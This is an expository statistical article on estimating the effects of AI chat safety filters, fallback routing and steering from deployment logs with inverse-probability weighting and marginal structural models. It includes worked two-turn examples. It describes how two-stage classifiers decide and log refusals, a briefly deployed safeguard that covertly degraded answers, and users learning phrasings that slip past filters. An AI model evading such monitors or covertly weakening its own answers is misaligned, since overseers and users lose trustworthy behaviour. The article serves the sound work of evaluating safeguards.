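# Estimating the effects of AI safety interventions from deployment logs when some intervention sequences are rare or absent

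## Safety interventions, deployment logs and the idea of weighting

Companies that run AI chat models use safeguards that act during conversations. A safety intervention is an action by a safeguard that changes or withholds the answer the model would otherwise have given. The companies also keep deployment logs, which record real conversations, the interventions made in them and the outcomes. These logs are the obvious place to look for evidence of whether the interventions cause better outcomes.

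Nobody designed the log as an experiment, though. The reasons safeguards act on some conversations and not others are usually closely related to how those conversations would have ended anyway. Epidemiologists face the same problem with medical records, because doctors give drugs to the patients who seem to need them. Two of the tools they use to address it are inverse-probability weighting (IPW) and marginal structural models (MSMs). Both require records that contain examples of every course of action under study. A safeguard that fires every time some condition holds can leave the log with no examples of not intervening under that condition.

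### What the interventions do and what they record

An output filter scores a conversation or a draft answer and may block or replace the answer. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, published in January 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a two-stage version. The first stage screens all traffic with a probe, a small classifier that takes little compute because it uses numbers the model already produces internally while answering. Exchanges that the probe flags go to a stronger classifier, which uses more compute and examines the user's message and the model's answer together. Only this second stage can refuse. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

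Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its filter often replaces an answer that an earlier filter would have blocked. Separate classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). When one fires, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and Anthropic acknowledged that some of the flagged requests were harmless.

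What users see and what gets logged depend on the product. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the apps switch models automatically and tell the user which model the request went to. Developers who use the programming interface get a block by default, with a structured reason, and can opt in to the switch. Anthropic's guide for these developers, *Refusals and fallback*, lists the fields they receive: a policy category such as "cyber" or "bio", the model that produced the returned answer, and an entry for every attempt, including declined ones. None of the fields describing a refusal is a risk score, so outside developers can tell that the filter fired, and usually for which policy category, but not how close the decision was. Anthropic's own records may well hold more. The model can also decline a request without the filter. In a billing guide, Anthropic warns that both kinds of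 refusal carry the same stop reason, so developers should use the category field to tell them apart.

One firing can affect many answers. After a switch, the interface may send later turns of the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour, which Anthropic calls sticky routing. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, 20.9% of the trials hit a refusal and ran on Opus 4.8 from then on. OpenAI's ChatGPT also has a router, which sends sensitive parts of conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to designated models (OpenAI, 2025). But Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that it routes message by message and that each switch is temporary (quoted in Willison, 2025).

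Steering changes how a model answers while it runs, without replacing the model, by adding instructions or changing its internal activations (the numbers mentioned above). OpenAI steers ChatGPT with added text. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes "safety summaries", which are short factual notes on earlier signs of risk, written by a separate model trained for safety reasoning. ChatGPT receives a note as context only when the note is relevant to a serious safety concern. It then answers more cautiously, for example by leaving out details or pointing the user toward help. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time.

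The other kind of intervention was in public use only briefly. Fable 5 was first released with a safeguard against requests to help build competing frontier models. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's original description in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. It said the safeguard would make the model less effective through altered prompts, steering vectors (directions added to the activations) or a small amount of extra training, and that users would not see this happen. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected loudly, and two days after the release Anthropic revised the description to say that the safeguard now switched to an Opus model, as the other new safeguards did. Logs from that week would therefore contain two quite different interventions on the same kind of request.

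### Why filtered conversations look worse

Simply comparing how often filtered and unfiltered conversations end in harm can give a misleading estimate of the filter's effect. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 conversations are risky and the other 900 are ordinary. The filter fires on 90 of the risky ones and, mistakenly, on 90 of the ordinary ones. A reviewer later marks every conversation that ended in harm, including any where the filter fired, since a person in distress may come to harm even after a blocked answer.

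| | Filtered | of which harmful | Passed | of which harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky (100) | 90 | 18 (20%) | 10 | 4 (40%) |
| Ordinary (900) | 90 | 1 (1.1%) | 810 | 18 (2.2%) |
| All (1,000) | 180 | 19 (10.6%) | 820 | 22 (2.7%) |

The filter halves the rate of harm among both risky and ordinary conversations. Yet in the bottom row, which combines the two groups, filtered conversations end in harm almost four times as often as the rest. This is because half of the filtered conversations were risky to begin with, compared with about 1% of the others, and that difference outweighs the filter's effect, a problem epidemiologists call confounding.

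The same reversal has occurred with real patients. *Marginal Structural Models to Estimate the Causal Effect of Zidovudine* (Hernán, Brumback and Robins, 2000) reports on 2,178 HIV-positive men, of whom 1,296 started the drug zidovudine and 750 died. The death rate of men on the drug was 3.6 times that of men off it. Adjusting for the men's health at the start of the study reduced the ratio to 2.3, so the drug still looked harmful. When the analysis also used weighting to account for changes in health during the study, the ratio fell to 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 0.96), so the drug appeared to lower the death rate. Hernán and his co-authors acknowledged that they had to assume they had measured every factor that influenced both treatment and survival, an assumption that no data can test.

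### One conversation standing for ten

Every conversation has two potential outcomes, $Y(1)$ if the filter fires and $Y(0)$ if the answer passes. The log records only one of them. The goal is to estimate the difference between their averages over all conversations, $E[Y(1)] - E[Y(0)]$, so each average must be estimated from the conversations where the log records that outcome.

To do this, the analyst needs to know how the recorded interventions were chosen. The logging policy is the rule, possibly partly random, that chose them. The propensity is the probability that this policy took a particular action, given the history of the conversation. In the example, the propensity depends only on whether the conversation was risky. Risky conversations had a propensity of 0.9 for filtering and 0.1 for passing, and ordinary ones had the reverse.

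IPW weights each conversation by the inverse of the propensity of the action it received. Only 10 of the 100 risky conversations passed, so each of those 10 has a weight of 1/0.1, or 10, and the 4 that ended in harm count as 40. Each of the 810 ordinary conversations that passed has a weight of 1/0.9, so their 18 harmful endings count as 20. The estimate with no filter is therefore 60 harmful endings in 1,000 conversations, or 6%. For a filter that fires on everything, the 18 harmful endings among risky filtered conversations count as 20, and the 1 among ordinary filtered conversations counts as 10. That estimate is 30 in 1,000, or 3%, which recovers the halving of the harm rate.

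Written out, with $A_i$ for the action taken in conversation $i$, $H_i$ for its history and $p(a \mid H_i)$ for the propensity of action $a$, the estimate of the average outcome under $a$ is

$$\hat{\mu}(a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\mathbf{1}\{A_i=a\}\,Y_i}{p(a\mid H_i)}$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{A_i=a\}$ is 1 if conversation $i$ got action $a$ and 0 otherwise. The reason it works is short. A conversation with history $H_i$ enters the sum with probability $p(a \mid H_i)$, and when it does, it counts $1/p(a \mid H_i)$ times, so the two cancel on average.

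They cancel only if the conversations that entered are representative of those with the same history that did not. If the filter let those ten pass because they were milder in some way that the log does not show, giving each a weight of ten wrongly treats the other ninety as equally mild. Even if the ten are representative, the estimate depends heavily on each of them. One more harmful ending among the ten would have raised the no-filter estimate from 6% to 7%.

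The example also assumes that the filter fires on a tenth of ordinary conversations, which is high. If every harmless query had the 0.05% chance of refusal that Anthropic measured on average, each refused query would have to represent 2,000 harmless queries.

### What if none had passed?

If the only change to the example is that the filter fires on all 100 risky conversations, 20 of which end in harm, the estimate for filtering everything is still 3%. The estimate for no filter now uses only the 810 ordinary conversations. Their 18 harmful endings are weighted up to 20, as before, so the estimate is 20 in 1,000, or 2%, which makes the filter seem to cause harm.

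The program produces this result without an error message. A risky conversation that passed would have a propensity of zero, and dividing by zero would stop the program, but the log contains no such conversation. The only sign of the problem is that the weights add up to 900 instead of about 1,000, because the calculation leaves out the 100 risky conversations, which mattered most.

The condition that has failed is called positivity. For a single decision, it requires that $p(a \mid h) > 0$ for every history $h$ that occurs and every action $a$ that the policy being evaluated could take in that history. Whether positivity holds therefore depends on which policy we want to evaluate. Estimating what would happen if the filter fired on every conversation doesn't require logs of conversations it let through, but estimating the effect of a looser filter does.

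Developers sometimes want to loosen an intervention. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic had most requests about biology and chemistry fall back to Opus 4.8, called this overly broad, and hoped to narrow it soon. Anthropic also described the fallback as automatic once a classifier detects such a request. Taken literally, this means that every flagged request had zero propensity of passing. However many flagged requests the log held, it would contain no Fable 5 answers to compare with those from Opus 4.8, so the comparison needed to estimate the effect of narrowing would be missing.

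### From surveys to HIV treatment, and to filters

Survey statisticians used these weights before researchers applied them to causal questions. Horvitz and Thompson (1952) studied surveys in which some units were more likely to be selected than others. They showed that dividing each sampled value by its probability of selection and adding up the results gives an unbiased estimate of the total. To apply this to causal questions, we treat the outcomes of the conversations that passed the filter as a sample, drawn with unequal probabilities, of the outcomes all conversations would have had without a filter.

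The problem is harder when decisions repeat. Robins (1986) studied workers exposed to hazards over many years. Those who fell ill tended to leave their jobs, which ended their exposure, so health was both a result of past exposure and a cause of later exposure. He worked out what can and cannot be learned from such data, at first using a method other than weighting. Robins, Hernán and Brumback (2000) introduced the MSM, a model of the average outcome under each possible course of treatment, which analysts fit by weighting. The zidovudine study was the companion to that paper.

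In HIV, the troublesome variable is the CD4 count, the number of a kind of white blood cell that the virus destroys. A low count predicted both that a man would soon start zidovudine and that he would die. Zidovudine, in turn, affected later counts. Ignoring those later counts leaves the confounding in place, but an ordinary regression that includes them compares men with the same current count, and so leaves out any effect the drug had by changing it. Hernán and colleagues instead weighted each man in each month according to how likely his treatment history was, given his counts and other measurements up to then. In the weighted data, the count no longer predicts who starts the drug, so the analyst doesn't need to hold it fixed.

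The risk of a user's latest message corresponds to the CD4 count. A risky message triggers the filter, and the user sees a refusal or an answer from a weaker model. The user may then write a clearer version of a harmless question, send a more desperate message, or write nothing. The filter scores the next message if there is one. In the Fable 5 apps, users can also react to a notice, whereas the withdrawn steering gave them only a worse answer to react to. Sticky routing adds a more direct link, because the last intervention can determine which model answers next regardless of what the user writes.

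Safety filters differ from doctors in a way that matters a great deal for positivity. Two doctors seeing the same patient may disagree about starting a drug, which makes it possible to compare similar patients who did and did not start it. A filter with a fixed threshold always takes the same action for a given score, so it provides no such comparison among cases with the same score. However, the developer can look up the filter's rule, while Hernán and colleagues had to estimate the doctors' behavior from the data.

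As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an MSM analysis of an AI system's safety-intervention logs. The laboratories publish how often their safeguards fire and how they perform in tests. OpenAI reported that its safety summaries and the accompanying training improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% when the risk was suicide or self-harm, and by 16% when the user might hurt someone else. These figures come from test conversations made to resemble high-risk ones, so they don't measure how the changes affected people using ChatGPT.

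## Stating which effect is to be estimated

A filter that makes one decision per conversation has a single average effect, but a filter that can act at every turn has many. Hernán and Robins (2024), in *Causal Inference*, explain that a repeated treatment has a well-defined effect only when the analyst has specified two courses of treatment to compare. In a ten-turn conversation, a filter can fire or not fire in 1,024 patterns, so the question "does the filter work?" could refer to any of more than half a million pairs.

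### Sequences, regimes and systems

An intervention sequence lists what the filter did at each turn of one conversation, with 1 for firing and 0 for letting the answer pass. Comparing (1,1) with (0,0) shows how outcomes would differ between a filter that fired on both turns of every conversation and no filter at all. This comparison is useful even though few developers would deploy a filter that always fires, because it measures the effect of the intervention itself and doesn't depend on how well the filter picks its targets.

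A regime is a rule for whether to intervene at each turn, given the history so far. "Filter when the risk score exceeds $c$" is a regime, and it leads to different sequences in different conversations. Deployed filters mostly work this way, so a developer thinking about loosening one usually wants to compare two regimes, such as thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9. A fixed sequence is a regime that ignores the history. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (Richardson and Rotnitzky, 2014) counts eight regimes for two yes-or-no decisions with one yes-or-no measurement between them: four fixed sequences and four regimes in which the second decision depends on the measurement. For a drug, the best regime almost always depends on how the patient is doing, because doctors have to stop treatment when it becomes toxic. Developers have a similar reason to make filters selective, since every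 refusal of a harmless request denies a user legitimate help.

Sometimes the question is about one intervention at one turn, such as what would have happened if the filter had let a particular answer pass. Defining that effect also requires stating what happens at later turns and whether the user may react. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes a method that changes one of the model's messages in a finished conversation and keeps the user's later messages as logged, so the effects it estimates exclude any change in what the user would have written. For a safety filter, such changes could account for a large part of the effect.

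A developer may instead want to know the effect of giving users one system rather than another. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) discusses this for political scientists who run experiments with chatbots. In its main example, a researcher randomly assigns people to a civil or an uncivil chatbot and then asks about their attitudes to democratic institutions. A participant who is a therapist calms the uncivil chatbot down, while an internet troll insults it and gets a much nastier conversation. Random assignment lets the researcher estimate the effect of being given the uncivil chatbot, but not the effect of the incivility people experienced, because they partly produced it themselves.

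Fresh and Shin distinguish four effects: the effect of assignment, the effect of one regime for the chatbot's messages rather than another (they call a regime a policy), the effect of one message given the history before it, and the effect of the conversation as a whole. The effect of a regime is among the easiest to estimate in an experiment, provided the system doesn't change during it, for example by learning from earlier users, but it is also the most aggregated. If a developer randomly gave half of all accounts a new filter, the comparison would show which system led to less harm, but not which of that system's interventions caused the difference.

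Fresh and Shin advise researchers to choose the effect before designing the study. An analyst working from logs can't redesign what has already happened, but the choice of effect still determines which conversations the log has to contain.

### Whose outcome, and by when

Outcomes can belong to a turn, a conversation or an account. Turn-level outcomes, such as whether the user's next message is risky, are plentiful and quick to score, but they may be poor evidence of whether anyone eventually came to harm. Conversation-level outcomes suit that purpose better, but using them requires that a filter's action in one conversation has no effect on the outcome of another. This condition fails when a user meets a refusal, opens a new conversation and gets the dangerous answer there. The log then records the harm under the unfiltered conversation, which makes the filter look better than it is. Analyzing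 whole accounts avoids the problem, but an account's sequence of interventions can cover months of use, and almost no two accounts will have the same one.

People's reactions can also change as they get used to a system. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, study trials of software that advises people such as doctors, and found that only 51 of 274 trials dealt with this kind of change. They define an immediate effect, which compares getting the software's help for the first time today with never having had it, and a habituation effect, which compares having had it all along with getting it for the first time today. The two add up to the total effect of always having help rather than never having it. They can have opposite signs, so a total near zero may mean that an early benefit wore off. They also define a skilling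 effect, which is the effect on people of losing the help after relying on it.

The same distinctions apply to filters. A user who is refused for the first time may ask a clearer question. By the twentieth refusal, the user may have learned which phrasings get past the filter. If a developer removed a filter from long-standing accounts, the results might differ from those for accounts that never had one.

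The time horizon settles which of these consequences count. It also raises a problem, because a refusal may cause the user to leave, and "filter at turn five" is undefined for a conversation that ended at turn three. One solution is to define each regime only for the turns that take place and to measure the outcome at a fixed time after the conversation starts. Analyzing only the conversations that reached turn five would be a mistake, because filtering at earlier turns helped determine which ones did. Sticky routing also requires deciding whether later answers from the fallback model count as new interventions or as consequences of the first.

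Finally, the analyst has to decide what to record as harm. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an automated judge that favors long answers. Having it score more examples gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. A judge that reads only the transcript could make a similar error with filters by marking every blocked answer as safe, regardless of what happened to the user. Harm also shouldn't be the only outcome measured, since a filter that blocks everything may well minimize it. A developer choosing between regimes also needs to know how many harmless requests each would refuse.

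### A two-turn example

Suppose a log holds 100,000 conversations, each with two user messages. Let $A_1$ be 1 if the filter fires at the first turn and 0 if the answer passes, and let $A_2$ be the same for the second turn. Let $L$ be 1 if the second message is high-risk, and let $Y$ be 1 if a reviewer later finds that the conversation ended in harm.

At the first turn, the filter fires at random on half of the conversations. Users then send a high-risk second message 30% of the time if the filter fired and 60% if it didn't. At the second turn, the filter fires on 90% of high-risk messages and 10% of low-risk ones. High-risk conversations end in harm 40% of the time if the filter doesn't fire at the second turn and 10% if it does. For low-risk conversations, the rates are 10% and 5%.

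| First turn | Second message | Second turn | Conversations | Harmful | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | High-risk | Passed | 3,000 | 1,200 | 40% |
| Passed | High-risk | Filtered | 27,000 | 2,700 | 10% |
| Passed | Low-risk | Passed | 18,000 | 1,800 | 10% |
| Passed | Low-risk | Filtered | 2,000 | 100 | 5% |
| Filtered | High-risk | Passed | 1,500 | 600 | 40% |
| Filtered | High-risk | Filtered | 13,500 | 1,350 | 10% |
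| Filtered | Low-risk | Passed | 31,500 | 3,150 | 10% |
| Filtered | Low-risk | Filtered | 3,500 | 175 | 5% |

The risk of the second message is a time-varying confounder, a changing feature that affects both the next intervention and the outcome. It is a problem here because the previous intervention also affects it.

To find the harm rate if the filter never fired, start with what users would do. If the first answer always passed, 60% of second messages would be high-risk. If the second answer always passed too, 40% of those conversations would end in harm, along with 10% of the rest. The rate is therefore $0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.28$. Robins's general version of this calculation, from 1986, is the g-formula:

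$$E[Y(a_1,a_2)]=\sum_{l}E[Y\mid A_1=a_1,\,L=l,\,A_2=a_2]\;P(L=l\mid A_1=a_1)$$

Here $Y(a_1,a_2)$ is the outcome a conversation would have under the sequence $(a_1,a_2)$. The important factor is the last one, which weights the harm rates by how common high-risk messages are after the first action $a_1$, rather than in the log as a whole.

For (1,0) the formula gives $0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.19$, for (0,1) it gives $0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.08$, and for (1,1) $0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.05 = 0.065$. Always filtering instead of never filtering would thus lower the harm rate by 21.5 percentage points.

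The formula also works for regimes. If the second action depends on the risk of the message, the action the rule prescribes replaces $a_2$ in each term. Under the rule "at the second turn, filter high-risk messages only," the harm rate is $0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.10$ if the first answer passes and $0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.10$ if the filter fires at the first turn.

The first filter has no single effect on harm, because its effect depends on what happens at the second turn. It lowers harm by 9 points if nothing filters the second turn, by 1.5 points if the filter always fires there, and not at all if the filter catches exactly the high-risk messages there. Under the mixed second-turn behavior in the log, the reduction is about 1 point.

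### Two comparisons that go wrong

Two ways of comparing the sequences give the wrong answer. The obvious one is to group the conversations by the sequence they received and compare how often each group ended in harm. The other is to adjust for the risk of the second message, by computing the harm rate at each risk level and then averaging those rates, weighted by the overall mix, in which 45% of second messages are high-risk.

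| Sequence | True rate | Raw rate | Adjusted for second-message risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 28.0% | 14.3% | 23.5% |
| (1,0) | 19.0% | 11.4% | 23.5% |
| (0,1) | 8.0% | 9.7% | 7.25% |
| (1,1) | 6.5% | 9.0% | 7.25% |
| (1,1) minus (0,0), in points | −21.5 | −5.3 | −16.25 |

The raw comparison gives only a quarter of the true effect because it compares an unusually safe unfiltered group with an unusually risky filtered one. Of the 21,000 conversations that were never filtered, just 14% had a high-risk second message, because the filter usually fired on such messages. If the filter never fired in any conversation, 60% would have one. Of the 17,000 conversations filtered twice, 79% had a high-risk second message, compared with the 30% that would have one if the filter always fired.

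Adjusting for the second message fixes that problem but hides the first filter's effect. In the adjusted column, (1,0) has the same rate as (0,0), and (1,1) has the same rate as (0,1). The first filter reduces harm in this example only by making high-risk second messages less common, and the adjustment removes that benefit from the estimate, which is the same problem as with CD4 counts.

*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, a medical methods guide, warns of both this blocked effect and collider bias. A small change to the example can illustrate collider bias. Suppose 30% of users are determined and send a high-risk second message whatever the filter does, 30% send one only if their first answer passed, and 40% never do. High-risk messages are then as common as in the original example, but determined users send all of them when the first answer is filtered and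 half of them when it passes.

Now suppose that when a high-risk message passes the second turn, determined users come to harm 50% of the time and others 30%. If nothing filters the second turn, a first filter cuts the overall harm rate from 28% to 22%. But among these high-risk conversations, the harm rate is 50% after a first filter and 40% without one. The filter looks harmful in this group because the users who remain in it after filtering are the determined ones. The g-formula still gives both overall rates correctly, even though the log doesn't record who was determined.

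These errors can be large enough to change a conclusion. *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* (Shinozaki and Suzuki, 2020) uses a constructed dataset of 15,000 imaginary people that lists all four potential outcomes, so readers can check each method against the truth. Exposure at both times lowered the risk of the outcome from 66% to 48%. The raw comparison showed an increase from 39% to 51%, and the usual adjustment gave 59% either way. The g-formula recovered the true figures.

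### What must be true of the log

The g-formula can be computed from any log that has conversations in the required cells, but the result is the effect of the interventions only if three assumptions hold.

Consistency means that if a conversation received the sequence $(a_1,a_2)$, then its recorded outcome is $Y(a_1,a_2)$. This requires "filtered" to have a definite meaning. If a log uses one flag for blocked answers, answers from a weaker model and hidden steering, then $Y(1,1)$ could refer to several different outcomes for the same conversation. Fresh and Shin raise the subtler worry that the same words may seem sincere after a respectful exchange and patronizing after a dismissive one. For a filter, this need not violate consistency if the log contains the earlier exchange, since the effect of a refusal can differ from one history to another.

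Sequential exchangeability means that, given the logged history, each intervention was unrelated to what would have happened under other actions. With two turns, this requires

$$Y(a_1,a_2)\perp A_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad Y(a_1,a_2)\perp A_2\mid A_1=a_1,\,L$$

where $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of." In the example both statements are true by construction, because chance decides the first action and the second depends on nothing except chance and the logged risk. Richardson and Rotnitzky explain that Robins thought of such data as five randomized trials, one at the first decision and four at the second, with a separate trial for each combination of first action and measurement. If the filter also responded to something that the log omits and that predicts harm, such as an attached image, the second statement would generally fail.

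Some logs can support estimates for fixed sequences but not for regimes that depend on earlier measurements. Hernán and Robins describe a clinic visit that the database doesn't record and that affects both a patient's first treatment and the next measured CD4 count. The data still identify the average outcome under any fixed sequence, but not under a regime that acts on the count. An unlogged product setting could cause a similar problem if it makes the first filter more likely to fire and also raises the next risk score, without making the user any riskier. The analyst then couldn't tell how often a threshold rule would fire at the second turn, because the logged scores would mix the filter's effect with the setting's.

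Positivity now has to hold at every turn. Writing $H_t$ for the history before the decision at turn $t$, and $g_t(h)$ for the action that regime $g$ takes after history $h$, it requires

$$P\big(A_t=g_t(h)\mid H_t=h\big)>0$$

for every history $h$ that could arise under the regime. In the example, estimating harm under (0,0) relies on the 3,000 conversations in which a high-risk message passed after an unfiltered first turn, which are 10% of the high-risk messages in that position. The rule that filters only high-risk second messages needs actions that the logging policy took 90% of the time. If the filter had caught every high-risk message, the log could still have supported an estimate for that rule, but not for (0,0) or (1,0).

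Fresh and Shin point out that almost every history in real text is unique, so the log rarely contains two different actions taken after the same history. Analysts have to replace the full history with a summary, such as a risk score and the number of earlier refusals. This makes more conversations comparable, but exchangeability then has to hold given only the summary, which is a stronger assumption.

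### Marginal structural models

Marginal structural models (MSMs) represent the average outcome under each sequence or regime. Shinozaki and Suzuki explain that they are marginal because they average over the whole population rather than holding features like the risk of the second message fixed, and structural because they describe potential outcomes rather than observed ones. Chen and Shpitser (2026) call MSMs "causal regressions" in *Score-Based Methods for Selecting Direct Causes in Reweighted Distributions*. An ordinary regression models $E[Y\mid A=a]$, the average outcome among conversations that happened to receive $a$, whereas an MSM models $E[Y(a)]$, the average if all conversations had received $a$.

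For the running example, the MSM is

$$E[Y(a_1,a_2)]=0.28-0.09\,a_1-0.20\,a_2+0.075\,a_1a_2$$

Without any filtering, the harm rate is 0.28. Filtering only the first turn lowers it by 0.09, and filtering only the second lowers it by 0.20. Filtering both lowers it by 0.215, less than the sum of 0.29, because the filters partly prevent the same harm. The model is saturated, meaning that it has as many coefficients as harm rates (four of each), so it fits the rates exactly without restricting how they are related.

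Leaving out the last term would mean assuming that each filter has the same effect whatever happens at the other turn. The closest fit to the four true rates would then be $0.261-0.0525\,a_1-0.1625\,a_2$. This gives harm rates of 26.1% for never filtering and 4.6% for always filtering, when the true rates are 28% and 6.5%. The difference between never and always filtering is still correct, at 21.5 points, but the fitted effect of adding the first filter to the second is 5.25 points instead of the true 1.5.

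Longer conversations require some such simplification. A saturated model for ten turns would need 1,024 coefficients, and most sequences would have few conversations or none. Richardson and Rotnitzky report that Robins introduced MSMs for this reason, since very few people in a long study follow any particular course of treatment, and a model lets the analyst also use data from those who followed similar ones. An analyst could assume, for instance, that harm falls by the same amount for every filtered turn, which takes only two coefficients. The drawback is that a refusal in the opening message must then have the same effect as one in the tenth.

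MSMs can also describe regimes. Richardson and Rotnitzky give the example of starting HIV treatment when a patient's CD4 count first falls below $x$, with a smooth curve for how the average outcome changes with $x$. For a filter that fires when the risk score exceeds $c$, an equivalent model might be

$$E[Y(g_c)]=\beta_0+\beta_1c+\beta_2c^2$$

where $g_c$ is the regime with threshold $c$. This is close to what a developer choosing a threshold wants to know. One conversation can also provide evidence about many thresholds: if its scores were 0.2 and 0.6 and the filter never fired, it is consistent with every threshold from 0.6 upward. The curve will give a value even for thresholds that the log can't support, though, and there the answer comes from the assumed shape.

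A model of fixed sequences can miss effects that matter for choosing a regime. If filtering the second turn prevented harm after high-risk messages and caused an equal amount after low-risk ones, every sequence could have the same average harm rate, and the MSM would show no effect. A rule that filtered the second turn only after high-risk messages would still reduce harm.

Shinozaki and Suzuki list confusing marginal structural models (MSMs) with inverse-probability weighting as a common mistake. The analyst uses an MSM to specify which effects of the interventions to estimate. Weighting is one way to estimate the MSM's coefficients, and it requires a separate model of how the filter behaved. The filter model must account for the risk of the second message, which is not in the MSM above. An error in either model can bias the results, even if the other is correct.

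## Preparing the logs and checking why each intervention happened

To weight a conversation, an analyst needs to know how likely its interventions were. An automatic filter acts only on inputs that a computer already holds, under a rule that the developer can look up, whereas a doctor may start a drug because a patient looks unwell and never record that reason. The developer still has to store the filter's inputs and its rule.

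### What to store at each turn

*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft service that chose, for instance, which story to put at the top of the MSN homepage. The service made some choices at random to learn from them, so its logs had to record the same things that IPW requires: the context, the action, the probability of that action and, later, the result. For a safety filter, the record might look like this.

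| Stored at each turn | Why |
|---|---|
| The filter's inputs at that moment | To reproduce the score and adjust for whatever influenced the action |
| Risk score, threshold and filter version | To know the rule and how close the decision was |
| Probability of the action | To compute the weight |
| Action the filter chose, and action the user actually got | To find overrides |
| Kind of intervention (block, weaker model, steering) | To keep "filtered" from covering several different things |
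| Version of the model that answered | To do the same for "passed" |
| Outcome grade, with its date and the grader's version | To correct for late or wrong grades |
| Conversation and account identifiers | To link turns and repeat users |

The log needs to store a copy of each decision's inputs, because the values a reference points to can change. Agarwal and colleagues saw systems store features as references to database entries that another process later updated. Suppose a filter uses the number of times an account has been refused. If the log only references the current count, an analyst who reads it a month later gets a count that includes refusals made after the decision, some of which the decision may have caused.

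Overrides are another common source of error. MSN's editors sometimes locked a story in place, and a typical system would then log the editors' story with the probability of the story the algorithm had chosen. Dimmery and Munger (2025), in *Enough?*, describe the same problem in recommender systems, where a model produces a propensity and then ad hoc rules written by engineers ("business logic") determine what happens. They add that even accurate propensities are of little use without knowing what the treatments were.

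Agarwal and colleagues stored an identifier for the policy behind each decision and generated the random choices from a recorded key, so that they could rerun any decision exactly. A filter's developer who kept the same records could audit the log by running the stored inputs through the stored version of the filter and counting how often the result matches the logged action. Mismatches suggest an override or a missing input.

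If nobody stored the probabilities, the analyst has to estimate them, and the estimates can be rough. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) used logs of 23 sessions from a pilot to estimate how likely an AI coach had been to choose each tool and each style of answer. The calibration error, which is the average gap between estimated probabilities and actual frequencies, was 0.050 for styles and 0.157 for tools. An error of 0.157 could turn a true propensity of 0.2 into an estimate of 0.36, which would cut the weight from 5 to 2.8. The paper does not claim an unbiased estimate of long-run effects.

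### What a known rule buys

When the log contains the filter's inputs and rule, sequential exchangeability follows from how the filter works. Narita and Yata (2021) show in *Algorithm is Experiment* that if an algorithm uses only certain inputs, plus perhaps a random draw, two cases with the same inputs have the same chance of each action. Narita and Yata applied this to US relief funds for hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic, which the government allocated by a formula. Ordinary regression suggested that each extra million dollars let a hospital take 5.58 more COVID-19 patients. Once they accounted for the formula, the estimated effect disappeared or turned slightly negative.

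A threshold filter makes the analyst's job easier still, because it reduces the whole text to one score before acting. Two conversations with the same score had the same chance of being filtered, however different their wording, so exchangeability holds given the score alone. This avoids Fresh and Shin's difficulty that almost every history in real text is unique. An analyst who knows the rule also doesn't have to estimate it. Aronow and colleagues note in *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are* (2021) that analysts who know only an algorithm's inputs usually adjust for those instead, which can be a hard estimation problem when the rule is complicated.

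### What it costs

This violates positivity. In the two-turn example, the filter catches a random 90% of high-risk second messages. Suppose instead that it fires whenever a message's score exceeds 0.8, and that 90% of the messages labeled high-risk score above that.

An analyst who adjusts only for the high-risk label finds a propensity of 0.1 for passing, so positivity appears to hold. But the high-risk messages that passed had lower scores than the rest and were probably milder. If 40% of them ended in harm, and 60% of the others would have done so had they passed, the true rate for high-risk messages is $0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.58$. With low-risk messages unchanged, never filtering would lead to harm in $0.6 \times 0.58 + 0.4 \times 0.1$, or about 39%, of conversations, while the weighted estimate would still be 28%.

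Adding the score to the adjustment removes this bias and makes exchangeability hold exactly. But the propensity of passing is then 0 above a score of 0.8 and 1 below it, so no score has examples of both actions to compare.

D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, show that the conflict is general. Adding variables makes it more plausible that the analyst has captured every common cause of treatment and outcome, but it also brings the variables closer to predicting the treatment perfectly for some group. The paper also proves that if every propensity lies between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$, no classifier can predict the action with accuracy above $1-\eta$. The analyst can use this bound as a quick check for extreme weights. If a classifier can predict the filter's action from the chosen variables 99.9% of the time, at least some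 conversations had a probability of 0.001 or less of receiving the filter or of avoiding it. A conversation that went against those odds would have a weight of 1,000 or more.

Some inputs affect the action but have no other connection to harm. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 in one data center and 0.9 in another, and users reach one or the other at random. For a score of 0.85, the data center determines the action. Adjusting for the score alone gives a propensity of 0.5, which is ideal, and adding the data center turns it into 0 or 1 for no benefit. *How to select predictive models for causal inference?* (2023) warns against including such variables, which statisticians call instruments. The developer should therefore store every input, but the analyst should leave the instruments out of the adjustment. It is hard to be sure that an input has no other connection to harm. If the data centers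 served different countries, for example, the data center probably would have one.

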